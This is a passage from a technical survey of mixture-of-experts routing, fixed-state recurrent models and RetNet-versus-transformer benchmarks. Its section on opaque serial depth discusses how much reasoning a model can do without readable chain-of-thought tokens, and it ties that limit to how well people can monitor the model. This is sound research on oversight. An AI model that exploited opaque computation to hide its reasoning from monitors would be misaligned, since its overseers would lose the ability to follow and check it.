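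Training treats fᵢ as a constant, so the gradient of the load-balancing loss with respect to Pᵢ is αNfᵢ. The loss therefore pushes down the routing probability of an expert with half the tokens twice as hard as that of an expert with a quarter, and it puts no direct downward pressure on an idle expert. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so lowering them for busy experts raises them for idle ones.

The loss is an imperfect measure of balance. Fedus and colleagues say that a uniform distribution minimises it, but *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) disputes this. For example, suppose there are two experts, and two tokens go to expert 1 with a probability of 0.51 each while a third goes to expert 2 with a probability of 0.99. Expert 1 has two thirds of the tokens but an average probability of only 0.34, and the loss is about 0.90, which is lower than the balanced value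 of 1. The gradient still pushes expert 1's probability down harder than expert 2's, and a slight push is enough to move the two tokens at 0.51. The loss can therefore work even though it is not lowest when the experts are used equally.

The main drawback of the load-balancing loss is that it can conflict with the language-modelling loss. When the best expert for a token is also the busiest, the language-modelling gradient raises that expert's score while the balancing gradient lowers it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, varied the balancing loss's weight, α, from 0 to 0.01 and found that low values led to collapse, while high values gave good balance but worse predictions. They used 0.001 as a compromise, whereas Fedus and colleagues chose 0.01 after trying values from 0.00001 to 0.1, so no single setting seems to suit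 every model.

The conflict also depends on which tokens the loss counts together. Chen and colleagues argue that computing the loss on small batches pushes the router to balance every batch, even one that is mostly code, when balance over the whole training text would be enough. Dai and colleagues relax the constraint by applying a weak penalty to individual experts and a stronger one to the total load on each processor, so a busy expert and an idle one on the same processor can offset each other. Omi and colleagues object to uniform balancing altogether because it spreads similar tokens over different experts, which then learn the same things.

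### A bias that changes the choice

Wang and colleagues' method balances the experts without a second loss. Each expert has a bias bᵢ, which starts at zero. For every batch, the software does the following:

1. It picks the k experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the score after the sigmoid.
2. It weights the chosen experts' outputs using sᵢ alone.
3. It counts the tokens cᵢ that went to each expert and compares them with the average count c̄.
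4. It updates each bias: bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(c̄ − cᵢ).

The update rate u is usually 0.001, so in each batch an overloaded expert's bias falls by 0.001 and an underloaded expert's bias rises by 0.001, however large the imbalance. In the earlier example, the sigmoid gives experts 2 and 3 values of 0.731 and 0.5. If expert 2 stays overloaded and expert 3 stays underloaded, the gap closes by 0.002 per batch, and after 116 batches expert 3 takes the second place for this token. The bias affects only which experts run, so expert 3's weight still comes from its original value of 0.5.

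No balancing gradient reaches the model, so balancing does not directly conflict with the language-modelling loss. In Wang and colleagues' tests, perplexity was slightly lower than with an auxiliary loss. The bias can still override the router by sending a token to an expert with a lower score. The update rate also needs tuning. At 0.0001 the expert loads balanced slowly, and at 0.01 the biases fluctuated late in training.

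*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) applies the method to brain scans and reports that it did not keep the load well balanced. The paper's modified version makes larger corrections for larger imbalances, subtracts the average bias after each update and caps the biases. Subtracting the average stops the biases from drifting up or down together. The original rule doesn't correct this drift, because adding the same number to every bias doesn't change which experts the router chooses.

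Another limitation is that the biases respond to totals over a whole batch. If half the texts use only expert 1 and the other half only expert 2, the totals are equal although each text is completely unbalanced. DeepSeek-V4 therefore combines the bias with a weak balancing loss on each sequence, so it still uses an auxiliary loss even though the basic method is called "auxiliary-loss-free".

The bias has to use counts from earlier batches, because counts from the current text would include tokens that the model is supposed to predict. The same problem rules out Expert Choice, in which each expert takes a fixed number of its highest-scoring tokens. This method balances the load perfectly, but whether an early token gets an expert can depend on the scores of later ones. Wang and colleagues calculate that a nine-layer model with 16 experts, and two per token on average, could leak more than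 50 bits per token in this way. About 15 bits are enough to identify the next token in a vocabulary of 32,000.

### Keeping router scores small

Training can be unstable even when the experts are balanced, because the scores can grow too large to represent accurately. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, represents numbers between 2 and 4 in steps of about 0.016, but numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 in steps of 8. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which magnifies the rounding errors. Zoph and colleagues give an example with ten scores of 128 and one of 128.5. Bfloat16 rounds the last one to 128, which lowers its softmax value from 0.142 to 0.091.

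Fedus and colleagues reduced the problem by computing the router in 32-bit numbers and most of the model in bfloat16. Zoph and colleagues found that this was not enough for their largest models and added the router z-loss:

L_z = (1/B) · Σ (log Σ exp(xᵢ))²

The inner sum runs over the experts and the outer sum over the B tokens in the batch. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the loss for one token is about 6. Adding 100 to every score leaves the softmax values unchanged but raises the loss to about 10,500. The z-loss therefore favours the smaller scores, which the computer can represent more precisely. Zoph and colleagues explain that capping the scores would not have the same effect, because the rounding has already happened by then.

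Zoph and colleagues multiply the z-loss by 0.001, and *OLMoE* (2024) reports fewer loss spikes and about 2 per cent slower training with the same setting. The z-loss adds another gradient unrelated to predicting text. It does not prevent collapse, so models that use it still need a balancing method. If every token had scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the z-loss would be low while experts 3 and 4 received no tokens.

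### When two experts nearly tie

None of these remedies removes the abrupt switch in the top-k choice. Suppose the four scores are 2, 1.0001, 1.0000 and −1, and the first three experts would output 10, 4 and −6. The router picks experts 1 and 2, and with softmax weights the output is 8.39. If the second and third scores swap, expert 3 runs instead of expert 2 and the output drops to 5.70. If the layer had run all four experts and weighted them by softmax, the same swap would have changed the output by about 0.0002.

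Rounding errors can reverse the order of two scores while the hardware is computing them. Rounding the finished scores can only create ties. Adding the same terms in a different order, for example, might make the second score 0.9999 instead of 1.0001. A dense layer is subject to the same errors, but its operations are continuous, so a small enough change in the input produces only a small change in the output. Later layers can amplify that change, but the model still uses the same parameters.

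A near-tie between two experts' scores matters only at the cut-off, because two selected experts that swap ranks both still run. When experts switch at the cut-off, the layer's output jumps by the weight of the expert at the cut-off multiplied by the difference between the two experts' outputs. If the weights add up to 1 and there are no biases, the lowest-scoring of eight active experts has a weight of at most one eighth, compared with one half when two are active, so a single switch tends to matter less in models with many small experts. However, scores for hundreds of experts are likely to lie closer together, which makes near-ties more common.

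Some routers apply a threshold as well as ranking the experts. Zoph and colleagues describe one that uses a token's second-ranked expert only if that expert's probability is at least a fifth of the first expert's. Near that threshold, a rounding error can change whether the second expert is used without changing the ranking.

Shazeer and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the top-k choice creates "theoretically scary discontinuities", but had not found them to be a problem in practice. In 2021, Fedus and colleagues listed hard switching as a possible source of unstable training. Li's thesis adds that an error can spread through the model. If an early router picks a different expert, every later router receives a different vector and may pick different experts as well.

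## What theory and small mathematical models show

A proof about an architecture applies to every model with that architecture, whatever its size or training data, but the limit it establishes may only matter for texts far longer than anyone uses.

### How much text a fixed state can copy

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that a model with a fixed-size state can't reliably copy a random text beyond a certain length. The argument runs as follows:

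1. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values.
2. With an alphabet of D tokens, there are Dᴸ possible texts of length L, all equally likely.
3. Once the model has read the text, what it writes depends only on the state. If two texts lead to the same state, they get the same output, which is correct for at most one of them.

The model can therefore copy at most 2ᵇ of the Dᴸ texts, so its probability of error is at least 1 − 2ᵇ/Dᴸ. For example, a ten-bit state has 1,024 values, but there are 17,576 three-letter strings, so the model can copy at most 5.8 per cent of them. The error exceeds one half whenever b is less than L log₂ D − 1.

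The bound applies to retention because its recurrent form carries only a fixed-size state from one token to the next. The proof holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation per token, so adding experts to a RetNet would not avoid the bound.

The bound does not prevent a transformer from copying, because its cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. It takes the last n tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the original and writes the token that follows. This can fail if the sequence occurs twice, as "to be" does in "to be or not to be". In a random text of L tokens, each drawn from D possible tokens, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ. For 1,000 random letters, this limit is 8.4 per cent with n = 5 and 0.3 per cent with n = 6. The transformer's width therefore only has to grow with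 the logarithm of the text length. Its memory still grows in proportion to the length, and the bound shows that this is unavoidable.

### Why recall fails before the bits run out

For a real RetNet, the bound is very loose. The state of the 6.7-billion-parameter model holds 67 million 16-bit numbers, or 1.07 billion bits, which is enough for about 72 million tokens at 15 bits each. A shortage of bits therefore would not explain a failure to copy a text of a few thousand tokens.

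Jelassi and colleagues make the same point about their own theorem and turn to experiments. They trained transformers and Mamba (the predecessor of Mamba-2) with about 160 million parameters, and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, with 40 million. To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. In another test, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly. Beyond that length, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately, while a transformer with a position encoding designed for the task stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

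Two lookup tasks help explain the difference. In both, the model was given a short sequence and had to find it in a longer string and write what came after it. When the short sequence was given after the string, the recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training, because they had to store everything in case it was needed. When it was given first, they could detect it in the string and ignore the rest, and they handled longer strings perfectly. Jelassi and colleagues also found that pretrained Mamba models copied worse than transformers, even when the state had enough bits to store the text.

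None of these experiments used retention, but its equations suggest two causes of failure, decay and interference. Interference happens because all the stored items share one matrix. Suppose a layer without decay stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and the value 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8). A query of (1, 0) should return 3, but it returns 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6 because the keys overlap. In the large RetNet, at most 256 keys per head can avoid overlapping altogether, because each key has 256 numbers.

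A rough calculation of the two causes' combined effect assumes that keys and values are random and that every token is stored with equal strength. In the slowest-decaying head, the total interference from all the other tokens is then about as strong as one freshly stored value. This interference is spread over the 512 numbers in a value, so its typical size in the direction of any particular value is 1/√512, or 4.4 per cent of a fresh value. A token 1,000 places back still has 14 per cent of its original strength and can be distinguished from the interference, but a token 2,048 places back has only 1.8 per cent, which is too weak to distinguish.

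A trained model can do better than the calculation suggests by writing unimportant tokens weakly or passing information through several layers, though weak writing doesn't help with random text, where every token matters. The calculation also leaves out training. Mamba needed far more examples than a transformer even for strings it could eventually copy, so part of the difficulty is learning a suitable way to store text.

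### Tasks that need many steps in order

Some tasks need little memory but many steps. Suppose five cups stand in a row and each token specifies two of them to swap. There are 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits are enough to store the current one. An LSTM can in principle update the arrangement at every token, because it computes each new state as a non-linear function of the old one.

A retention layer can't do this directly. It multiplies the old state by γ regardless of which cups are swapped, so a swap can't rearrange what the state already contains. The state holds a fading record of the swaps, and later layers have to compute their combined effect. They could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and one more each time the number of swaps doubles, but the number of layers is fixed.

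Attention has the same limitation because it also computes weighted sums over earlier tokens in parallel. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers is equivalent to a shallow circuit, whose depth is constant or grows with the logarithm of the text length, depending on the assumptions. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that circuits of constant depth and reasonable size can't track swaps of five objects over arbitrarily long sequences. Retention's parallel form uses the same sums and products as attention, without softmax, so under the same assumptions retention can't track these swaps either, and its state gives it no advantage over a transformer on this task.

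Even much simpler tracking is difficult for a single retention layer. Jelassi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that LSTMs easily learn to track a small variable over long texts, while transformers fail to generalise. They take this as an advantage of recurrent models, but it may not extend to retention. If a text sets a variable to −1 twice in a row and then to 1, even the fastest-decaying head in the RetNet experiments would hold 1 − 0.97 − 0.94 = −0.91, which has the wrong sign.

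Other linear layers are more flexible. DeltaNet's update swaps two rows of the state exactly when the write strength is 2, the key is (1, −1)/√2 and the value is zero. A DeltaNet whose write strength can reach 2 could therefore follow the cups one swap at a time.

### Opaque serial depth

A model can also get round the limit by writing down its intermediate steps, such as the arrangement of the cups after every swap, as reasoning models do in a chain of thought. People who monitor the model can then read those steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure how much a model can do without writing anything down. They define its opaque serial depth as the longest chain of operations that does not pass through a readable token. If this depth is low, the model has to write out any long sequence of reasoning.

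The definition counts operations on at most two numbers each and lets independent operations run in parallel. Adding eight numbers therefore takes three rounds, and adding n numbers takes log₂ n, rounded up. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. A model's depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. That circuit is hard to find for a large model, so published figures are upper bounds based on known circuits.

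For a model with L layers, vectors of length D and T tokens, the bounds are:

| Architecture | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |

In a transformer, the longest chain of dependent steps runs through the layers. Each layer sums over the length of a vector several times, and over the tokens when it attends to earlier ones. In a recurrent network, the chain also runs through the state at every token. Summing n numbers in parallel takes about log₂ n steps, so with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 8,192 tokens, the longest chain is 800 steps in the transformer and about 99,000 in the recurrent network, ignoring constant factors.

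Retention's parallel form gives it a much lower bound than the one in the second row, where it might seem to belong. Computing the queries, keys and values takes O(log D) rounds, as does computing the dot products of queries and keys. Multiplying each score by γⁿ⁻ᵐ takes one more round, since these powers are constants. Adding up the weighted values takes log₂ T rounds, and normalisation, the gate and the feed-forward block take O(log D). Over L layers the total is O(L(log T + log D)), the same order as for a transformer. This bound also holds when the model generates text with the recurrent form, because the definition depends on the function, not on how the software computes it.

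Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures so that people can still follow a model's reasoning. Their list of architectures has no separate case for layers with an equivalent parallel form. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) consider such layers in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a follow-up from Redwood Research. They conclude that Mamba adds only a logarithmic overhead and DeltaNet a somewhat larger, polylogarithmic one. They don't discuss retention, but it is an easier case than Mamba because its decay doesn't depend on the input. Their definition also allows a circuit to add numbers in a different order, so the small rounding differences between retention's forms don't affect the result.

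The constant factors can still matter. Sheffield and colleagues find that Kimi-K3, a model with Kimi Delta Attention layers, has a much higher depth per layer than standard transformers. They consider this "somewhat concerning" for monitoring, though probably less concerning than reaching the same depth by stacking more layers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude from a single comparison that MoE probably lowers serial depth. Their automatic calculator gives a depth of 4,096 for an MoE transformer with 11.4 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model of similar active size. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the experts, because the MoE model has 28 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, while Gemma has 48 layers and vectors of 3,840 numbers. The calculation also assumes a text of 512 tokens for the MoE model but the maximum length for Gemma.

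Text length probably matters least. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive by hand a depth of 8,482 + 16 log₂ T for Gemma, where T is the text length in tokens, so cutting the text from 131,072 tokens to 512 would lower the depth by only 128. The number of layers matters more but can't account for the whole gap. Gemma 3 1B has only 26 layers and narrower vectors than the MoE model, yet the same calculator gives it a depth of 5,728. Gemma's additional normalisation steps may be part of the reason.

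Experts run in parallel, so adding more makes a layer wider, not deeper. Replacing a dense model's feed-forward blocks with equally wide experts, and changing nothing else, would increase the depth slightly because summing eight experts' outputs takes three more rounds of addition. MoE can reduce depth only if it achieves the same quality with fewer layers, which this comparison doesn't test.

The figures also depend heavily on the counting method. For Gemma 3 1B, the automatic calculator gives 5,728 and the calculation by hand gives 4,490. Sheffield and colleagues, who allow each operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, get 1,954. They also find that operations with little connection to reasoning can make the depth high. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeated normalisation of small sets of 16 numbers adds about 12,200 to the depth, although it uses no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues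 regard this as a flaw in their measure, but argue that the measure is still useful for spotting much larger changes, such as the 1,000-fold increase in depth when a model feeds its hidden vectors back into itself for 1,000 steps without producing text.

### When a balanced router tips over

Small models have also helped to explain the self-reinforcing feedback behind routing collapse. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces this feedback to two experts with one score each. At every step, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the router picks an expert at random using them. The chosen expert's score rises in proportion to a feedback strength a, and both scores shrink towards zero at a forgetting rate f. When the steps are small, the difference y between the scores follows:

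dy/dt = a tanh(y/2τ) − fy + h

Here h is a built-in preference for one expert and τ is the softmax temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. (Kiselev writes γ for f and T for τ.) Near zero, tanh is close to its input, and it levels off at 1 as its input grows.

When h is zero, feedback increases a small lead y at a rate of ay/(2τ) and forgetting reduces it at fy. The lead therefore dies out if a is below 2fτ and grows if a is above it. With f = τ = 1, the threshold is a = 2. Solving the equation shows that the leading expert ends up with about 75 per cent of the tokens at a = 2.2 and 93 per cent at a = 3.

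Above the threshold, the imbalance can persist after the preference that started it is removed. At a = 4, a router that favours expert 1 switches only when the built-in preference for expert 2 exceeds about 1.07. Kiselev also adds a balancing term of strength ρ, which reduces the effective feedback to a − ρ. With a = 3, balancing makes equal use stable only once ρ reaches 1. This fits a small regression experiment in which weak penalties hardly changed the final load but stronger ones greatly reduced the imbalance.

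In another experiment, Kiselev trained two small experts to classify handwritten digits. A built-in preference for one expert lowered accuracy, and a balancing penalty largely prevented this. Collapse hardly affected accuracy unless each expert was too small to do the whole task alone.

With N experts, equal use becomes unstable to small departures from balance at a = Nfτ, so adding experts raises this threshold. With 64 experts and f and τ equal to 1, the threshold is 64, but the same equations also have a stable solution at a = 10 in which one expert gets 99.7 per cent of the tokens. A large enough disturbance early in training could therefore cause collapse well below the threshold.

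The model is much simpler than a real training run. Its scores don't depend on the token, so it can't be used to distinguish collapse from useful specialisation. Kiselev also doesn't estimate a or f for any language model. The model assumes that every expert always has some chance of being picked, but when Kiselev's small networks picked only the top expert, some experts became practically impossible to bring back into use. The smooth equations don't predict this.

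### Whether a neglected expert can recover

*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) derives its equations from gradient descent instead of assuming a feedback rule. The main model has one target and outputs the softmax-weighted average of all the experts' outputs. Training reduces the squared distance between this average and the target.

If the experts can't learn, the router may concentrate on a few of them because this gives the best answer. Suppose three experts output 0, 4 and 10 and the target is 12. Starting from equal weights, the router moves towards giving all the weight to the third expert, since no weighted average of the outputs can exceed 10. Xu and colleagues prove a general version for routers whose loss has fallen below a certain level.

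If the experts can learn, even slowly, the long-run result is different. Their outputs change until the error disappears, and the router stops changing before any weight reaches zero. Imbalance is permanent in Kiselev's model because an expert gains from being picked even when the output is already correct, whereas in Xu and colleagues' model the push on the router weakens as the error shrinks.

This doesn't guarantee that every expert remains useful. Xu and colleagues' lower bound on an expert's weight depends on a constant that grows as the experts learn more slowly. If that constant is 10, an expert that starts with a weight of one eighth is guaranteed a weight of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the model, an expert with a weight that small still contributes slightly to the output and gets a small gradient, but a top-k router would not run it.

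Recovery can also be very slow because softmax makes the gradient of a small weight small. With two experts and a steady advantage for the neglected one, recovery time is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the neglected expert's starting weight. Recovering to a weight of 5 per cent takes about 120 times as long from 0.01 per cent as from 1 per cent. With more experts, recovery can be much faster if the loss gradient pushes down hardest on the experts with the most weight. Recovery time then grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and starting from 0.01 per cent takes less than four times as long as starting from 1 per cent.

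Xu and colleagues checked these rates by solving their own equations numerically, which confirms the mathematics but not that real routers follow it. They also trained a six-layer transformer with eight experts per layer, two of them active, on news text without load balancing. They first lowered one expert's average probability to between 0.5 and 4 per cent. Then they compared normal training with training in which they removed a difference between the router gradients of that expert and a competitor on one class of text. Recovery meant an average probability of at least 5 per cent at two evaluations in a row:

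| Setting | Pairs of runs | Average time to recovery, normal training | Delay after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropped tokens | 16 | 796 steps | 44 steps |
| Capacity factor of 1.25 | 8 | 811 steps | 59 steps |

Each run lasted 1,024 steps, and experts that had not recovered by the end count as taking 1,024 steps in the averages. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for both delays lie above zero, so the gradient difference seems to help neglected experts recover. But the effect is modest, and Xu and colleagues chose this summary of recovery after seeing the results. They also say that a control is needed that changes the gradients by the same amount in another direction.

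The experiment doesn't test whether recovery time grows with 1/ε or with log(1/ε). The answer may depend on the optimiser, since Xu and colleagues show that for two experts, other update rules give logarithmic or bounded recovery times. They trained the transformer with AdamW, which scales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean a small step.

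## Controlled comparisons of retention with attention

Sun and colleagues compared RetNet with transformers of the same size by training both at 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens in sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. They report that perplexity was comparable overall, and lower for RetNet above about two billion parameters.

### The 2023 results

At 6.7 billion parameters, RetNet averaged 69.51 per cent on seven tests of common sense and reading, against 66.07 for the transformer. COPA and Winograd account for about two thirds of the gap. Both tests are small (the usual COPA set has 100 questions), so chance could explain a good part of the gap. On the other five tests, RetNet's average lead is 1.7 points. With four worked examples in the prompt, RetNet averaged 69.76 per cent on the seven tests and the transformer 66.44.

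The two-billion threshold is also less certain than it looks, because each architecture was trained only once at each of three sizes. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had 77 tokens per parameter and the largest had 15. RetNet's lead might therefore come from learning faster early in training rather than from size.

Sun and colleagues also measured perplexity on the last 128 tokens of a text while varying how much text came before:

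| Context in tokens | Transformer | RetNet | RetNet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 13.55 | 13.09 | 0.46 |
| 1,024 | 12.56 | 12.14 | 0.42 |
| 2,048 | 12.35 | 11.98 | 0.37 |

RetNet gains from longer context, but the transformer gains slightly more each time the context is lengthened. This is what one would expect if decay makes distant text harder to use, although the difference is small and 2,048 tokens is too short to show how it changes at longer contexts.

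RetNet's speed advantage depends heavily on which transformer implementation it is compared with. When training on sequences of 8,192 tokens, the 6.7-billion-parameter RetNet processed 17,459 words a second, against 2,754 for a transformer with plain attention and 16,230 for one with FlashAttention. Its advantage over the FlashAttention transformer was 8 per cent, compared with 15 per cent at 1.3 billion parameters. This is still a respectable result, since the RetNet code was ordinary PyTorch without hand-optimised routines.

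Sun and colleagues report that RetNet generated text 8.4 times faster than a transformer at a length of 8,192 tokens and used 70 per cent less memory. Much of the memory saving arises because the transformer's attention heads did not share their keys and values, which made its cache large. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 13.4 gigabytes, and the cache for eight texts of 8,192 tokens would add 34.4 gigabytes. A RetNet with one state per text would need 14.5 gigabytes in all, 70 per cent less than the transformer's 47.8. If groups of eight heads shared their keys and values, the transformer's total would drop to 17.7 gigabytes and RetNet's saving to 18 per cent. The saving would grow again with longer texts or more users.

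To find out which parts of the layer mattered, Sun and colleagues removed them one at a time from a 200-million-parameter model trained on about five billion tokens:

| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Full RetNet | 26.05 |
| Same decay rate in every head | 27.02 |
| No GroupNorm | 27.54 |
| Keys of 64 numbers instead of 256 | 27.68 |
| No swish gate | 27.84 |
| No decay | 27.86 |

Each change made the model 4 to 7 per cent worse, so the design does not depend mainly on any one part. We can infer little from the order of the last four rows without repeated runs. In the same set-up, RetNet beat four earlier efficient designs, the best of which reached 29.97, but the comparison did not include an ordinary transformer.

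The experiments provide the least evidence about training stability. Sun and colleagues write that GroupNorm improves it, but their ablation reports only perplexity. They also describe training as "quite stable" without giving figures, and their recipe included several safeguards: an initialisation method chosen to keep training stable, gradient clipping, and a marker at the start of each sequence, which they found helped both stability and performance. Their description therefore doesn't establish whether retention is more or less stable than attention under the same recipe. They also did not test recall.

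### A second team trains RetNet

*Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (2023) introduced gated linear attention and used RetNet as one of its baselines. Its team had an interest in showing that RetNet could be improved on. But a badly built baseline is less likely because the team was in contact with RetNet's, and each team's paper thanks a member of the other.

The team trained models of 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens and models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion, with the same text and tokenizer for every design. The transformer followed the Llama models, with rotary position embedding and a newer kind of feed-forward block, and RetNet got the newer block too. The results for the larger size were:

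| Model | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy | FDA | SWDE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.85 | 50.9 | 27.4 | 66.6 | 31.5 |
| RetNet | 18.64 | 48.9 | 14.3 | 42.8 | 34.7 |
| Mamba | 17.06 | 50.0 | 6.2 | 41.4 | 35.2 |
| Gated linear attention | 17.22 | 51.0 | 19.9 | 50.6 | 42.6 |

The average accuracy covers six common-sense and question-answering tests. The last three columns show results on recall tests, in which the model has to extract information from a text or answer questions about it.

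RetNet's perplexity was 11 per cent higher than the transformer's. This does not refute Sun and colleagues, who claimed an advantage only above two billion parameters. If anything, the trend with size favours RetNet, since its perplexity was 14 per cent higher at 340 million parameters (32.33 against 28.39). The gap narrowed even though the larger models had more tokens per parameter, which counts against the idea that RetNet outperforms the transformer only when training is short. The learning rate may also have contributed to RetNet's higher perplexity, since all the models in this study used a peak of 0.0003, half of what Sun and colleagues had chosen for their 1.3-billion-parameter RetNet.

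None of these studies repeated the comparison at 6.7 billion parameters, so the claim that RetNet overtakes the transformer still rests on the original runs. The second study did show that RetNet doesn't match a well-tuned transformer at every size.

### Recall falls further than perplexity

The 1.3-billion-parameter RetNet was two points behind the transformer on the six ordinary tests, but it scored only about half as much as the transformer on FDA and about two thirds as much on SWDE. Both FDA and SWDE require the model to extract specific facts from a text, so an approximate memory of the text helps little. The gap was much wider at 340 million parameters, where RetNet scored 2.9 on FDA against the transformer's 21.4, and 13.3 on SWDE against 42.2.

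On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, every model with a fixed-size state beat the transformer, by contrast. Attention therefore does not win on every test of recall. The information-extraction tests are closer to what the copying theorem is about, and on them the ranking was the same at both sizes: transformer, gated linear attention, RetNet, Mamba. Gated linear attention also beat RetNet on an artificial task that ordinary attention solves perfectly, in which the model sees pairs of tokens and must later give the partner of each one it is shown.

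Mamba scored low even though its perplexity was better than RetNet's. Its decay depends on the input, but its state is smaller. The second team attributes gated linear attention's lead over Mamba to a larger state and its lead over RetNet to selective forgetting. These explanations fit the scores, but the models also differ in other ways.

An ablation isolates the decay more cleanly. The team changed only the decay in a 340-million-parameter model with gated linear attention and trained each version on seven billion tokens:

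| Decay | Training perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.21 |
| Fixed, one rate per head, as in RetNet | 16.55 |
| Set by the input, one rate per head | 15.56 |
| Set by the input, one rate per channel | 14.77 |

The third row has the same kind of decay as Mamba-2, so it comes closest here to a direct comparison between RetNet and that layer. Letting the input set the decay rate lowered the loss by about 0.06, more than the 0.002 and 0.023 that Qin and colleagues found for two such designs. The loss fell in all three cases, but the size of the benefit evidently depends on the details.

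Removing decay altogether raised perplexity by 40 per cent here, but by only 7 per cent in the RetNet ablation. This may be because a RetNet without decay still marks position by rotation. The equations for gated linear attention include no rotation, so without decay the state is a plain sum that does not preserve order.

### Beyond the training length

A fixed-size state doesn't guarantee good predictions beyond the training length. The second team trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on sequences of about 2,000 tokens and measured perplexity at later positions. On held-out text from the training collection, RetNet and gated linear attention kept working up to 18,000 tokens, while Mamba struggled beyond 4,000. On a collection of books, gated linear attention did better than RetNet at most positions. The team describes failure beyond the training length as a known weakness of transformers.

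RetNet's fixed decay probably helps it here. In the slowest-decaying head of the RetNet paper's language models, the combined weight of all earlier tokens reaches 98 per cent of its maximum after 2,048 tokens, so the state after 18,000 tokens is much like the states in training. But the state is stable because the decay steadily shrinks the contribution of older tokens, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model can still repeat a name from position 1,000.

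Training on longer texts helped all three recurrent designs. The team tried sequences of 8,000 tokens and a less demanding method. This method cuts a text of 24,000 tokens into 12 segments and passes the state from one to the next, but does not send gradients back across the cuts. For gated linear attention, the two methods gave nearly the same perplexity.

None of these studies tests RetNet with noise added to its input or with its weights rounded to eight or four bits. Yang and colleagues list vision systems that use retention on difficult data, such as murky underwater images, but these systems don't show whether retention tolerates noise better than attention.

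During training, the parallel form of gated linear attention divides the keys by the product of the decay rates. If the rate were 0.5 for 200 tokens, the product would be about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, too small for a 32-bit number, and the division would fail. The second team's software avoids this by working with logarithms and doing part of the calculation at full precision. Retention doesn't need this division because its decay depends only on distance. If a very small decay factor rounds to zero, the only effect is to drop a token that had almost no weight.

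### How many attention layers a hybrid needs

If recall is the main weakness of linear layers, a few full-attention layers might fix it while the rest keep memory use low. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained hybrids with six kinds of linear layer: RetNet, gated linear attention, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, HGRN and HGRN-2. HGRN's state is a vector, while HGRN-2 keeps a matrix and uses one minus the decay rate as the key, so each channel takes in new content only to the extent that it forgets the old.

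For each kind of linear layer, they tried 24, 12, 6 and 3 linear layers per full-attention layer, as well as no full attention. They trained models with 340 million parameters on 20 billion tokens and models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They report 72 models in total, although the combinations they describe, plus a transformer at each size, add up to 62.

The ratio hardly affected ordinary language tests. RetNet's average across the two sizes stayed between 0.468 and 0.472 whatever the mix. At 1.3 billion parameters, its best hybrid scored 0.547 against the transformer's 0.548. Recall did change. Wang and colleagues measured it with RULER, a set of long-text tests that include finding stated values, following chains of references and counting frequent words. The transformer scored 0.423, and the hybrids as follows:

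| Linear layers per full-attention layer | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Gated linear attention | HGRN-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No full attention | 0.320 | 0.356 | 0.144 | 0.203 |
| 24 | 0.417 | 0.341 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 12 | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.288 | 0.368 |
| 6 | 0.371 | 0.425 | 0.330 | 0.434 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.436 | 0.332 | 0.395 |

On this basis they recommend three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer, using Gated DeltaNet or HGRN-2 for the linear layers. These mixes roughly match the transformer's recall, and only a seventh to a quarter of the layers need a cache.

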